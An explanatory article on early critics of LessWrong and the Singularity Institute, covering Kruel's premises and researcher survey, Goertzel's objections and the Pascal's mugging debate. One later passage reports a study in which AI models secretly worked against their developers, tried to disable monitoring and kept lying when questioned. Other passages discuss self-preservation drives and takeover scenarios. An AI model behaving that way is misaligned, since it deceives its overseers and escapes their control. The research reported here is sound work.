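# Early critics of LessWrong and the Singularity Institute: RationalWiki, Alexander Kruel and others

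## LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and their first critics

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded in 2009. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity whose staff argued that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity and asked for donations to prevent this. Between 2009 and 2013, the blog and the charity attracted a small, persistent group of critics. They disputed the argument about AI and the appeal for money, and several of them thought the community behaved like a cult.

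The charity, SIAI, is older than LessWrong and dates from July 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. When LessWrong opened in February and March 2009, Yudkowsky moved his old posts there as its first content. These posts, arranged by theme, became known as the Sequences, and regulars expected newcomers to have read them. SIAI took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, and many older pages on its website now carry that name.

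### How the blog fed the charity

Yudkowsky openly explained why he had spent years writing about reasoning when his worry was AI. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that many causes benefit when more people think clearly, because seeing the case for them takes more rationality than usual. He gave SIAI as an extreme example. After years of getting nowhere with its message, he turned to "creating rationalists" instead. He added that not all of them would take up his project, and that this was fine.

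Many of MIRI's larger donors first came across it through Yudkowsky's writing. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that staff asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first found the organisation. Of the roughly 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and another four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. These answers don't show why people gave, but in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous supporter recalls looking into the charity and its papers mostly as a sanity check, "after I had been convinced to donate by my interactions on LessWrong".

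SIAI also ran LessWrong, the site where people discussed SIAI's claims. MIRI (2013) told LessWrong's readers that it maintained the site and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. None of this was secret, and at least one regular said in 2010 that he didn't begrudge SIAI the use of the blog to find donors.

The charity was tiny. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other SIAI staff and published his notes, which listed four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A fellows programme, which brought in promising people for a few months at a time, cost about $15,000 a month, and staff said it had almost paid for itself in donations. Total spending was around $500,000 a year.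 Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, between a third and a half.

Staff also told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using more money, though a project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Only weeks earlier, SIAI had finished a public drive to raise $125,000, which two large donors had promised to match. Staff explained that a slight surplus let them seize opportunities and hire good people. In a January 2012 comment on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that SIAI's representatives had since implied that they could use more money but had not said what for. Funding later grew, and the sums MIRI listed for the year from March 2013 add up to about $1.66 million, roughly a third of it from a single gift in the cryptocurrency XRP.

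### The argument for giving

SIAI's case was spread over hundreds of posts. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had not found a clear logical statement of it, so he wrote his own. SIAI did have a short overview, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and it had its fundraising appeals. Put together, these sources give an argument of five steps:

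1. People can, in principle, build a machine more intelligent than themselves.
2. Such a machine could improve its own design, and the improved version could do so again, until it left human abilities far behind. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. On LessWrong the fast version went by the name FOOM.
3. Very few of the minds that could possibly exist would care about people. Human values are also complex and fragile, so an AI with goals that were only roughly right might still do away with us.
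4. Someone therefore has to work out how to build Friendly AI, SIAI's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people, before anyone builds the other kind. The research problem, as staff described it to Karnofsky, was how a program can keep rewriting its own code and still hold on to one overall goal.
5. The whole future depends on this and hardly anyone works on it, so money given to SIAI does more good than money given elsewhere.

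The last step rests on expected value. To find the expected value of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$E = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

In an August 2010 comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Nick Beckstead gave an example. With about seven billion people alive, an effort that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 70 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that reduction saves seven lives in expectation. When the stakes are very large, the expected benefit can be sizable even if the probability is tiny, and much of the later quarrel about donations was over whether a sensible person should act on such calculations.

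SIAI put this reasoning directly to donors. It opened *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) by asking whether readers wanted to maximise "the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent", then discussed the intelligence explosion and ended with a request for money. It also quoted one of the matching donors, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, who warned that humanity has only one shot at getting the transition right. In a LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky advised small donors to discount each cause by the probability that its claims are true, then give only to the one with the highest return per dollar. One reader in LessWrong's thread on the Tallinn-Evans challenge reported sending $15 each to SIAI, VillageReach and the Khan Academy, and admitted that spreading the money felt more comfortable.

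Refuting one step does not necessarily refute the others. John Danaher, in *The Singularity* (2012), separated the debate into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis, each with its own supporting arguments. One LessWrong commenter argued in 2010 that speed hardly mattered, because a future that nobody had deliberately made friendly would drift away from human values slowly if not suddenly. On that view, a critic who refuted FOOM would have shown little except that there was more time.

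### The critics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized SIAI years before LessWrong existed. In its early documents, SIAI dismissed government regulation as unworkable and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, thought this a fundamental error. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and that their owners would choose the values, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He argued that only a public movement that forced regulation on these owners could protect everybody else. He also complained that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "valid" for the programmers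 to define. Hibbard was an early source for the social criticism as well, since he found in SIAI's people a contempt for ordinary voters that reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s.

By 2005 SIAI had a new proposal, Collective Volition, in which a powerful program would predict what humanity as a whole would want and act on that. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) replied that the prediction might never settle on a single answer. He found it hard to imagine SIAI beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense to true AI, and expected the government to seize the project if it did. His forecast about who would own the strongest systems has held up well, but his mathematical argument was weaker. He used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, together with a disputed argument by Roger Penrose, to suggest that an AI with provably stable goals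 would be less capable than a human. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, but it doesn't follow that the safety of a particular program is one of them.

The editors of RationalWiki, a collectively written wiki that mocks pseudoscience and movements its editors distrust, kept further from LessWrong than its other critics in those years, though one of them, David Gerard, also commented there. The wiki's tone is clear in a 2021 copy of its article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where the caption under his photograph calls it his "meat suit". Nick Szabo, who wrote on law, economics and computing, used his own blog to attack the reasoning from tiny probabilities.

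The novelist Charles Stross had written fiction about runaway AI and was tired of readers who took him for a believer. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), he argued that human-level AI is unlikely, and so is superhuman AI. He reasoned that human intelligence arose in a body and persisted because it helped that body survive. He also thought that nobody would pay for a machine that is lazy or moody or has plans of its own, and that ethical concerns about switching off conscious software might delay the research. He expected machines that respond to our needs instead. His other two arguments concerned copying minds into computers, which he thought would set off a religious war, and the idea that we live in a simulation, which he said nobody inside one could test. He conceded that he could not prove any of this impossible, but he thought it unwise to live as though it were coming.

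Hanson, who had himself argued at length against Yudkowsky's FOOM, was unimpressed. He answered in *Stross on Singularity* that knowing AIs would differ from humans is little help in predicting when they will arrive, how fast they will improve or how concentrated the growth will be. This seems right, because SIAI's argument depends on a machine that is good at reaching goals, and Stross mostly gave reasons not to build an artificial person.

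Two of the critics were partly insiders. Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, was donating to SIAI when he asked, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), what evidence supported its claims. He later wrote a long series of essays and questioned AI researchers by email. The user multifoliaterose argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that Yudkowsky's public statements put people off the cause so badly that donations to SIAI did net harm.

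Karnofsky and Goertzel judged SIAI by the standards of their own professions. Karnofsky took the danger from AI seriously but didn't think SIAI was a good place to donate. Goertzel had been SIAI's director of research while it was helping to fund his OpenCog project, which it had seeded in 2008, and he was still an adviser in 2010. He accepted that advanced AI might wipe out humanity but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely.

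The main texts and events, in order:

- February and March 2009: Yudkowsky opens LessWrong.
- 4 May 2010: RationalWiki's editors create their page on LessWrong.
- June 2010: Karnofsky publishes his first doubts about SIAI on GiveWell's blog.
- August 2010: Kruel's question and multifoliaterose's first post appear on LessWrong.
- 29 October 2010: Goertzel publishes his objection.
- February 2011: Karnofsky interviews SIAI's staff.
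- June 2011: Stross and Hanson exchange posts.
- 2011 and 2012: Kruel posts AI researchers' answers to his questions.
- 11 May 2012: Karnofsky posts *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) on LessWrong.
- July 2012: Szabo writes "Pascal's scams".
- 2013: SIAI becomes MIRI and publishes Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of their 2008 exchange.
- April 2014: MIRI reports where its larger donors came from.

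Yudkowsky did not rate most of this criticism highly. In a comment that Rice quotes, he called Karnofsky's 2012 post the second attempt at informed criticism of SIAI, after Hanson's.

### What their evidence could show

Much of the criticism consisted of argument. An argument can expose an undefended premise, or a slide from "possible" to "likely", but it rarely shows that the feared event won't happen. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, thought a reasonable person could assign any probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to the first step in the argument for a Singularity. He thought a probability of 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet had. Applying the same range to three successive steps gives a combined probability of anywhere from 0.001 to 0.73. Good arguments could change a reader's estimate within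 that range, but could not easily move it outside.

Kruel's survey provided an outside check on SIAI's confidence, which would need explaining if most AI researchers had never heard of the danger or were unconcerned by it. But experts may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A commenter on Kruel's 2010 post reported that the philosopher David Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one-half. The commenter added that, because of a stigma around the subject, Chalmers would probably not have said so publicly for some time if SIAI had not invited him to speak.

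Even if the danger is real, a donation can be a poor use of money if the recipient is unlikely to reduce it. A critic can argue this without settling any question about intelligence explosions. But calculating a donation's value requires a probability of success that no one can measure, so a donor and a critic can do the same calculation and get results that differ by a factor of a million.

RationalWiki's editors and multifoliaterose relied more on how community members answered doubters, what they deleted and how they talked about their founder. This evidence doesn't directly bear on whether AI is dangerous, since even a cult can hold true beliefs. It matters more to a reader in Kruel's position, who said he lacked the education to judge SIAI's claims himself and so had to decide whether to trust the people making them.

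## Kruel's case against the AI risk argument, and his survey of AI researchers

Kruel's first complaint was that he could not check SIAI's argument. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, posted in August 2010 and revised the following January, he agreed that the community's beliefs were internally consistent, but said the same was true of good fiction. He objected that estimates were based on other estimates and no outsider had reviewed them, yet people were donating considerable sums on the strength of what he called "a castle in the air". He wrote that superhuman AI might be a valid speculation, but that nobody should base a whole movement on it without some other kind of evidence.

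He also asked why so few other people were alarmed. The novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Hanson all knew the subject, yet none of them was giving all he had to SIAI. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had not shown support either. Educated people outside the community told Kruel that too many questions were open to put this danger ahead of nearer ones.

Yudkowsky answered point by point. He said that if Kruel was unsure, he should put a lower probability on SIAI's claims and then compare causes as usual. For the arguments behind FOOM, he referred Kruel to his 2008 debate with Hanson. He wrote that suspending judgement "is not a realistic policy", presumably because a donor has to do something with the money in the meantime. He thought scientists would not review SIAI's work because reading very long arguments earns them no prestige. As for the silent experts, he said that good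 reasoning is rare and that many people who teach it don't use it.

This was little help to Kruel, who didn't see how to find the probability in the first place. He asked where the formulas and variables were. He wrote that if somebody told him a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would ask what unaffiliated experts thought, and would not accept "do you have better data than me" as an answer. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can test such a claim by destroying the world, so people have to reason from known physics. That is true, but many independent physicists can check the reasoning about a collider, while few outsiders were checking SIAI's.

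### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel came to the question as someone trying to build the machine. He had blogged about his AI project, and SIAI sympathisers filled the comments with hopes that it would fail before it killed everybody. In his October 2010 essay, Goertzel named their view the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AI without a proof of its safety is highly likely to end the human race. He reconstructed the argument from four premises and gave his opinion of each:

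- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. He doubted this, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it. He thought this possible but could not put odds on it. He expected it only after an AI had plainly matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.
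- Unless the AI had a provably friendly design, such a takeoff would probably end in a machine with no respect for people's right to exist. He had no strong view, and thought experiments with early systems would show what the odds depended on.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he objected that SIAI had shown something frightening to be possible and then talked as though it were likely. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, since a proof needs an exact definition of "safe" and nobody had one. The closest thing to a provably safe AI he knew of was a design of his own, which would need an infeasible amount of computing power. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide whether to go further. He acknowledged SIAI's reply that one of these early systems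 might take off before anybody had learned from it.

Like Kruel, Goertzel pointed to well-informed people who were not convinced, among them Hanson, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom turned out to be a poor example, because his book *Superintelligence* (2014) became the best-known statement of many of the ideas Goertzel rejected.

### Nine premises

By March 2012 Kruel had an argument of his own. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) he listed nine premises that he thought had to be true together before SIAI could be a donor's best choice. The first five concern FOOM:

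- **P1:** Fast self-improvement is logically possible. Kruel noted that Fermat's Last Theorem took almost four hundred years to prove, and that extra computing power might bring sharply diminishing returns.
- **P2:** It is physically possible.
- **P3:** It is economically feasible. Physics allows antimatter bombs, he wrote, but producing the half gram needed to match Hiroshima would take two billion years.
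- **P4:** It is the default result of building a general AI. Kruel expected designers to set limits on time, space and energy, and saw no reason why a machine that makes paperclips should want to take over the universe.
- **P5:** People will develop such an AI quickly, so they will have no time to learn from small mistakes.

The other four concern the charity:

- **P6:** SIAI can solve the problem of Friendly AI.
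- **P7:** SIAI does not itself increase the risk, for example by making discoveries that spies could steal.
- **P8:** SIAI does not bring about something worse than extinction. Kruel feared that a not-quite-friendly AI might create "a living hell".
- **P9:** It makes sense to support SIAI now.

Under P1 he also argued that intelligence alone does not give anyone power. He imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and strategists to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would run out of ammunition, and their knowledge would not get them a factory. Commenters cited the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec empire, and Kruel answered that the rest of Mesoamerica held out for more than a century. The commenter gwern had a better reply, that an AI would not need to build an industrial civilisation because it could use the existing one.

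On P4, Kruel wrote that an AI will not care about being switched off unless somebody programs it to care. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued the opposite in 2008, saying that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal.

### Multiplying the premises

Kruel wrote his conclusions as two formulas, in which the symbol ∧ means "and":

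$$P(\text{FOOM}) = P(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge P_3 \wedge P_4 \wedge P_5)$$

$$P(\text{CHARITY}) = P(P_6 \wedge P_7 \wedge P_8 \wedge P_9)$$

The second takes the first five premises as true. An argument of this kind is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any premise fails, so each added premise can only lower the overall probability. Kruel gave no probabilities, but invented ones show how much the result depends on them. If the five FOOM premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the product is about 3%. At 0.9 each, it is 59%. With all nine premises, the totals are 0.2% and 39%. The formula does not show which premise probabilities are correct.

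The premises are not independent, however. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so P3 already contains P1 and P2. Gwern objected that Kruel was counting the same doubt several times, and showed how far one could take this. Suppose a rule says that nobody may be more than 99% sure of anything. Two premises then give at most 98%. Split each into three smaller ones and the maximum falls to 94%, although nobody has learned anything new. To avoid this, each factor has to be a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true:

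$$P(\text{FOOM}) = P(P_1)\,P(P_2 \mid P_1)\,P(P_3 \mid P_1 \wedge P_2)\cdots$$

If P3 has a probability of 0.5, then the probability that P1, P2 and P3 are all true is also 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 for each of the three gives 0.125, which is too low. If P4 and P5 are also at 0.5, the correct total is 12.5%, but multiplying all five probabilities gives about 3%. Kruel's formula was correct as he wrote it, but he had described each premise as adding a penalty, and he conceded that he had been "simply wrong" about double counting.

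Other commenters thought the argument did not need some of its premises. P4 was unnecessary because an outcome can happen without being the default, P5 because FOOM could come in a thousand years, and P7 because SIAI could do some harm and still do more good than harm. One reader thought P9, that it makes sense to support SIAI now, repeated the conclusion.

Yudkowsky had already told Kruel in 2010 that FOOM was the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning that any one of them would be enough. A reader of the 2012 essay listed some routes that don't require an AI to keep redesigning itself. A few crucial improvements might give it a huge advantage over people. There might be enough spare hardware to run a whole society of AIs, or its processors might simply be much faster than neurons. Three independent routes with a probability of 3% each make the outcome about three times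 as likely as one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^3 \approx 0.09$$

Kruel had tried to answer this reply in an earlier essay, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*. In his example, Mary might go to the supermarket because she is hungry, because she is thirsty or because she needs a coffee machine. Any one of these reasons is enough, but she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. A shared requirement like this can remove much of the gain from having several routes. Suppose all three routes need one premise that has a probability of 5%, and each then has an independent 60% chance of success. Each route has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 4.7%.

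The disagreement is therefore about which requirements the routes share. Kruel thought they all required explosive self-improvement, whereas the routes through spare or faster hardware seem to need only a general AI. He answered that such an AI might not be able to solve anything that people with good software couldn't. One commenter on the earlier essay thought the dispute over form was pointless, since any such claim can be rewritten as a set of alternatives or as a set of joint requirements. The dispute has continued nonetheless. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 made catastrophe depend on six conditions all being met, with Nate Soares, who in 2022 treated it as the result of any one of several conditions.

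Kruel's argument about donations did not require the danger to be small. He supposed that unfriendly AI had a 60% chance of wiping people out and that some other danger had a 10% chance. If *A* is the probability of solving the AI problem and *B* the probability of solving the other one, then the other cause is at least as good whenever

$$0.6A \le 0.1B, \quad\text{that is,}\quad A \le \tfrac{1}{6}B$$

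If the other problem has a 30% chance of being solvable, AI is the better cause only when its own chance is above 5%. This is correct, but Kruel had no figure for *A* or *B*, only reasons to think Friendly AI very hard. One commenter replied that a Friendly AI would also protect people from most other dangers, so it was worth more than the comparison assumed. Kruel was less hostile to SIAI than the essay suggests. He wrote in the comments that he would give SIAI a share if he were dividing up the world's resources, but would not choose it as his only cause. He called his opinion on the subject "highly volatile".

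### What the AI researchers told him

By March 2012 Kruel had also sent questions to more than 400 AI researchers and computer scientists. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 people he interviewed, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. He asked them by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable politics and no global catastrophe. He also asked for the probability that badly done AI would lead to human extinction.

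Twenty people gave all three dates, and their median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. These dates gave little support to the view that human-level AI was centuries away. However, most of the answers on extinction that AI Impacts reproduces are very low. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Paul Cohen said near zero, Tim Finin 0.001, Brandon Rohrer under 1% and Peter Gacs near 1%.

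A few respondents thought very differently. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and expected them to survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some. Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said that the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Kruel quoted Legg to cast doubt on P1, because Legg admitted that extra computing power might bring diminishing returns, though Legg was apparently still worried.

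The survey has serious weaknesses. If both of Kruel's counts are right, he interviewed fewer than one in ten of the people he wrote to. Some of the others replied only with scorn, including one who thought SIAI had "sprinkled enough mathematics and logic over their fantasies" to look respectable. If the scornful mostly stayed out of the interviews, the published answers overstate how worried the field was. Of the 27 people whose predictions were detailed enough for a later dataset, AI Impacts classes ten as researchers on general AI. Such researchers were a small minority in the field, and people who choose that work probably expect it to succeed sooner than their colleagues do.

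The survey's wording also caused problems. Kruel defined "badly done" AI as a general AI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. If Goertzel was right about proofs, this definition covers any self-modifying AI that anyone could build. The question set no deadline for extinction, and respondents pictured different disasters. William Uther discussed machines like those in *Terminator*, while J. Storrs Hall discussed a military doomsday device. Pei Wang thought probability was the wrong tool altogether.

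It is also unclear how much weight these researchers' expertise deserves on this question. People who build AI programs know what those programs can't yet do, but have no experience of a machine far more capable than its makers. Even so, the answers made SIAI's confidence harder to justify, since several people who knew the technology had now considered the question and dismissed it.

Kruel also cited LessWrong's own survey, in which 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% ranked unfriendly AI as the most fearsome threat to human survival. This is weaker evidence than he hoped, because a person can rank another threat first and still think AI very dangerous.

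AI researchers later became more worried. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Kruel had named Grace in 2012 among those who knew the Sequences and still disagreed about the risk. The questions and samples differ too much for an exact comparison with his interviews, and most of the researchers invited in 2023 did not answer, but an estimate of 5% is no longer unusual in the field.

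### The premises in 2026

Kruel used Fermat's Last Theorem to show how slowly hard insights come. Andrew Wiles found the proof in the 1990s. A machine that put his proof into a form that a program can verify would not have shown that it could discover the proof, which is a different task.

However, AI now makes discoveries of its own. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones. Kruel had argued that new ideas need a society of minds with different goals and plenty of real-world feedback. AlphaEvolve does rely on trial and selection, but it worked towards one goal and got its feedback from a program, so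 his requirement now looks too strict for mathematics. His argument is stronger for discoveries that, unlike proofs, depend on slow experiments or new factories.

He was also confident that an AI could not hide its plans from its makers: "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection." Gwern replied at the time that programmers hold contests to write harmful code that looks innocent. Another commenter expected developers to make a complicated AI easy to debug, since otherwise they would never get it to work. But today's developers train their systems instead of writing them line by line. The result is an enormous set of numbers, and an engineer can read all of them without learning what the system is trying to do.

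*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes tests for deception in leading AI models. The researchers gave the models a goal and staged situations where secretly working against their developers would serve it. Several models did so, in some cases by trying to switch off a monitoring mechanism, and OpenAI's o1 usually kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. The researchers caught the models by recording what they did, so people can sometimes detect such behaviour, but a model can lie even if its makers can inspect it.

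Self-improvement is harder to judge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that AI's growing role in AI research might produce an intelligence explosion under certain conditions. But growth that approaches infinity by a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested, and much depends on how long each cycle of improvement takes. Kruel was right that nobody had settled P1 to P3 in 2012, and the speed of self-improvement is still disputed. Goertzel's expectation of a gradual approach has held up better than the fear that an early system would suddenly take off. Researchers have also had years to run the kind of experiments on real AIs that he wanted.

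The demand for evidence has also returned, again from people building AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, yet they can find no standard argument to answer. Goertzel made nearly the same complaint fifteen years earlier. They quote one disputed claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict", much as nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would enjoy ice cream. This is difficult to test in advance. A commenter on the essay objected that it is unfair to count only empirical evidence, which is roughly what LessWrong's regulars told Kruel in 2010.

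Kruel still follows AI closely. Reletter's May 2026 listing for his free newsletter, *Axis of Ordinary*, shows 1,312 issues. The newsletter comes out twice a week and consists largely of links to AI research. One issue from that month quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who expects a crisis "very soon" if AI mathematics keeps improving at its current rate. Kruel has put a line from Seneca beside his own name: "We are more often frightened than hurt". The listed issues give no estimate of how dangerous he now thinks AI is.

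## The charge that AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

Kruel and Goertzel doubted the argument that AI is dangerous. Other critics objected to the multiplication that turned the danger into a reason to donate, and they took their name for the mistake from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2007 post on Overcoming Bias. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

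The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The mugger's number has four arrows and is far larger still.

Almost anyone would laugh and keep the five dollars, but it is hard to find a rule that justifies this. One formal version of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction, gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. If the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis is *K* bits long, its starting probability is roughly

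$$P \approx 2^{-K}$$

The mugger can write 3^^^^3 in a few symbols, so he can threaten vastly more people while making his story only slightly less probable. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3. Pascal's original wager offers infinite rewards, and one can say that rival gods cancel each other out. Finite threats needn't cancel exactly, and even the smallest difference would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate this way would neglect the whole Earth because of such a threat. He had no solution, but wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

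In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in which Pascal hands over his wallet, and he credited Yudkowsky with the name. Critics then used the name against SIAI. Yudkowsky protested in 2013 that he had invented it "to illustrate something that I thought was a fallacy". But the label kept spreading, and *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) begins with a complaint that people had come to attach it to any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes.

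### Three objections under one name

A critic who called SIAI's appeal a Pascal's mugging might mean that the catastrophe is very improbable, that a donation is very unlikely to change the outcome, or that nobody can estimate the probabilities at all. Many critics ran these together. A calculation with invented numbers helps to separate them:

$$E = r \times f \times \frac{d}{D} \times N$$

Here *r* is the probability of the catastrophe, *f* the fraction of that risk that a programme of work removes, *D* the cost of the programme, *d* the donation and *N* the number of people alive. Suppose the risk is 10%, $10 million of work cuts it by a tenth, and somebody gives $1,000:

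$$E = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000$$

The donation lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in a million, which is unsurprising because it pays for one ten-thousandth of the programme. The whole programme lowers the risk by one percentage point. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2013, arguing that when a large effort either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar necessarily changes the probability of success by a very small amount.

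Now suppose a mugger offers a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>40</sup> lives. The expected value is 10<sup>10</sup> lives, more than a million times the donation's, so a person who goes by expected value alone will pay the mugger. But nothing supports a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> over one of 10<sup>-50</sup>, which would make the expected value a ten-billionth of a life.

The donation can also do far less good. If the risk is one in a million instead of one in ten, $1,000 saves 0.08 lives, which is $12,500 a life. The result is the same if the risk stays at 10% but the work removes only a millionth of it. In 2011, one commenter on GiveWell's blog estimated that GiveWell's standard for health charities was under $1,000 a life, so either change would make a health charity the better choice. If nobody can tell whether the right figure is a tenth or a millionth, the calculation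 can't show which donation is better.

SIAI's staff made calculations like this too. In a talk that LessWrong's readers were still arguing about in 2013, Salamon gave an 80% probability that people eventually build AI, 80% that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, 40% that people manage the safeguards, and 30% that current work is the reason they do. Multiplied together, these give about 7.7%. Yudkowsky thought some of the inputs looked suspiciously middling, but said that a chance of around 7% was nothing like Pascal's wager, since sane people start internet companies on such odds. A critic disputed the 30%. He replied that a donation matters only if everybody dies when MIRI goes unfunded and survives when it gets the money, and he saw no reason to think this likely of an organisation without impressive results elsewhere.

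Another commenter thought any reasonable person who heard "8 lives saved per dollar donated" would consider it a Pascal's mugging. The invented donation above also saves eight lives per dollar, but the only tiny probability in it is the donor's own share. A startling result is a good reason to check the inputs, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Szabo and Baez

Szabo mainly objected to the quality of the numbers. In July 2012 he warned against "Pascal's scams", meaning movements that ask people to hope for, or worry about, very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. The LessWrong thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo* opens with a report that he had confirmed he meant singularitarians, including Hanson.

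Szabo gave the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which seems to justify almost $1 million of effort. The odds are known in a lottery, but he wrote that outside lotteries a low probability is almost always a sign of poor evidence. *Probability* (2013), a repost of part of his essay, gives his first reason for distrusting such estimates, that there is usually no feasible way to tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. At one in a billion, a chance at the same prize is worth only $1. A little new evidence could change the estimate by a large factor in either direction.

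This uncertainty alone does not make the bet a bad one. Someone who thinks the two figures equally likely to be right should act on their average, about 1 in 2,000, which still makes the prize worth $500,000 of effort. Szabo's conclusion also depends on his passing claim that imagination and bias push such estimates up, so new evidence will usually bring them down. This is plausible for a frightening story about the future, but it needs its own evidence.

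In the LessWrong thread, one commenter called the essay a terrible misrepresentation, because SIAI's staff had rejected such reasoning and argued that the risk was quite probable. Another answered that SIAI's work also had to be likely to avert the risk. Huge stakes do not in themselves make an outcome hard to influence, and a third commenter pointed out that people have positive reasons to think a perpetual motion machine is impossible but had no comparable reasons to think Friendly AI was.

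The mathematician John Baez, who interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog, had a different objection. In the comments on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he explained that he might choose a high chance of doing a small good, such as teaching mathematics, over a tiny chance of doing a very large one, such as preventing a hostile AI from taking over. He didn't think either choice was irrational. *John Baez on Charity* quotes him as saying that "you shouldn't always maximize expected utility if you only live once". A commenter who had asked him and others where to donate said that he thought Médecins Sans Frontières was a good choice.

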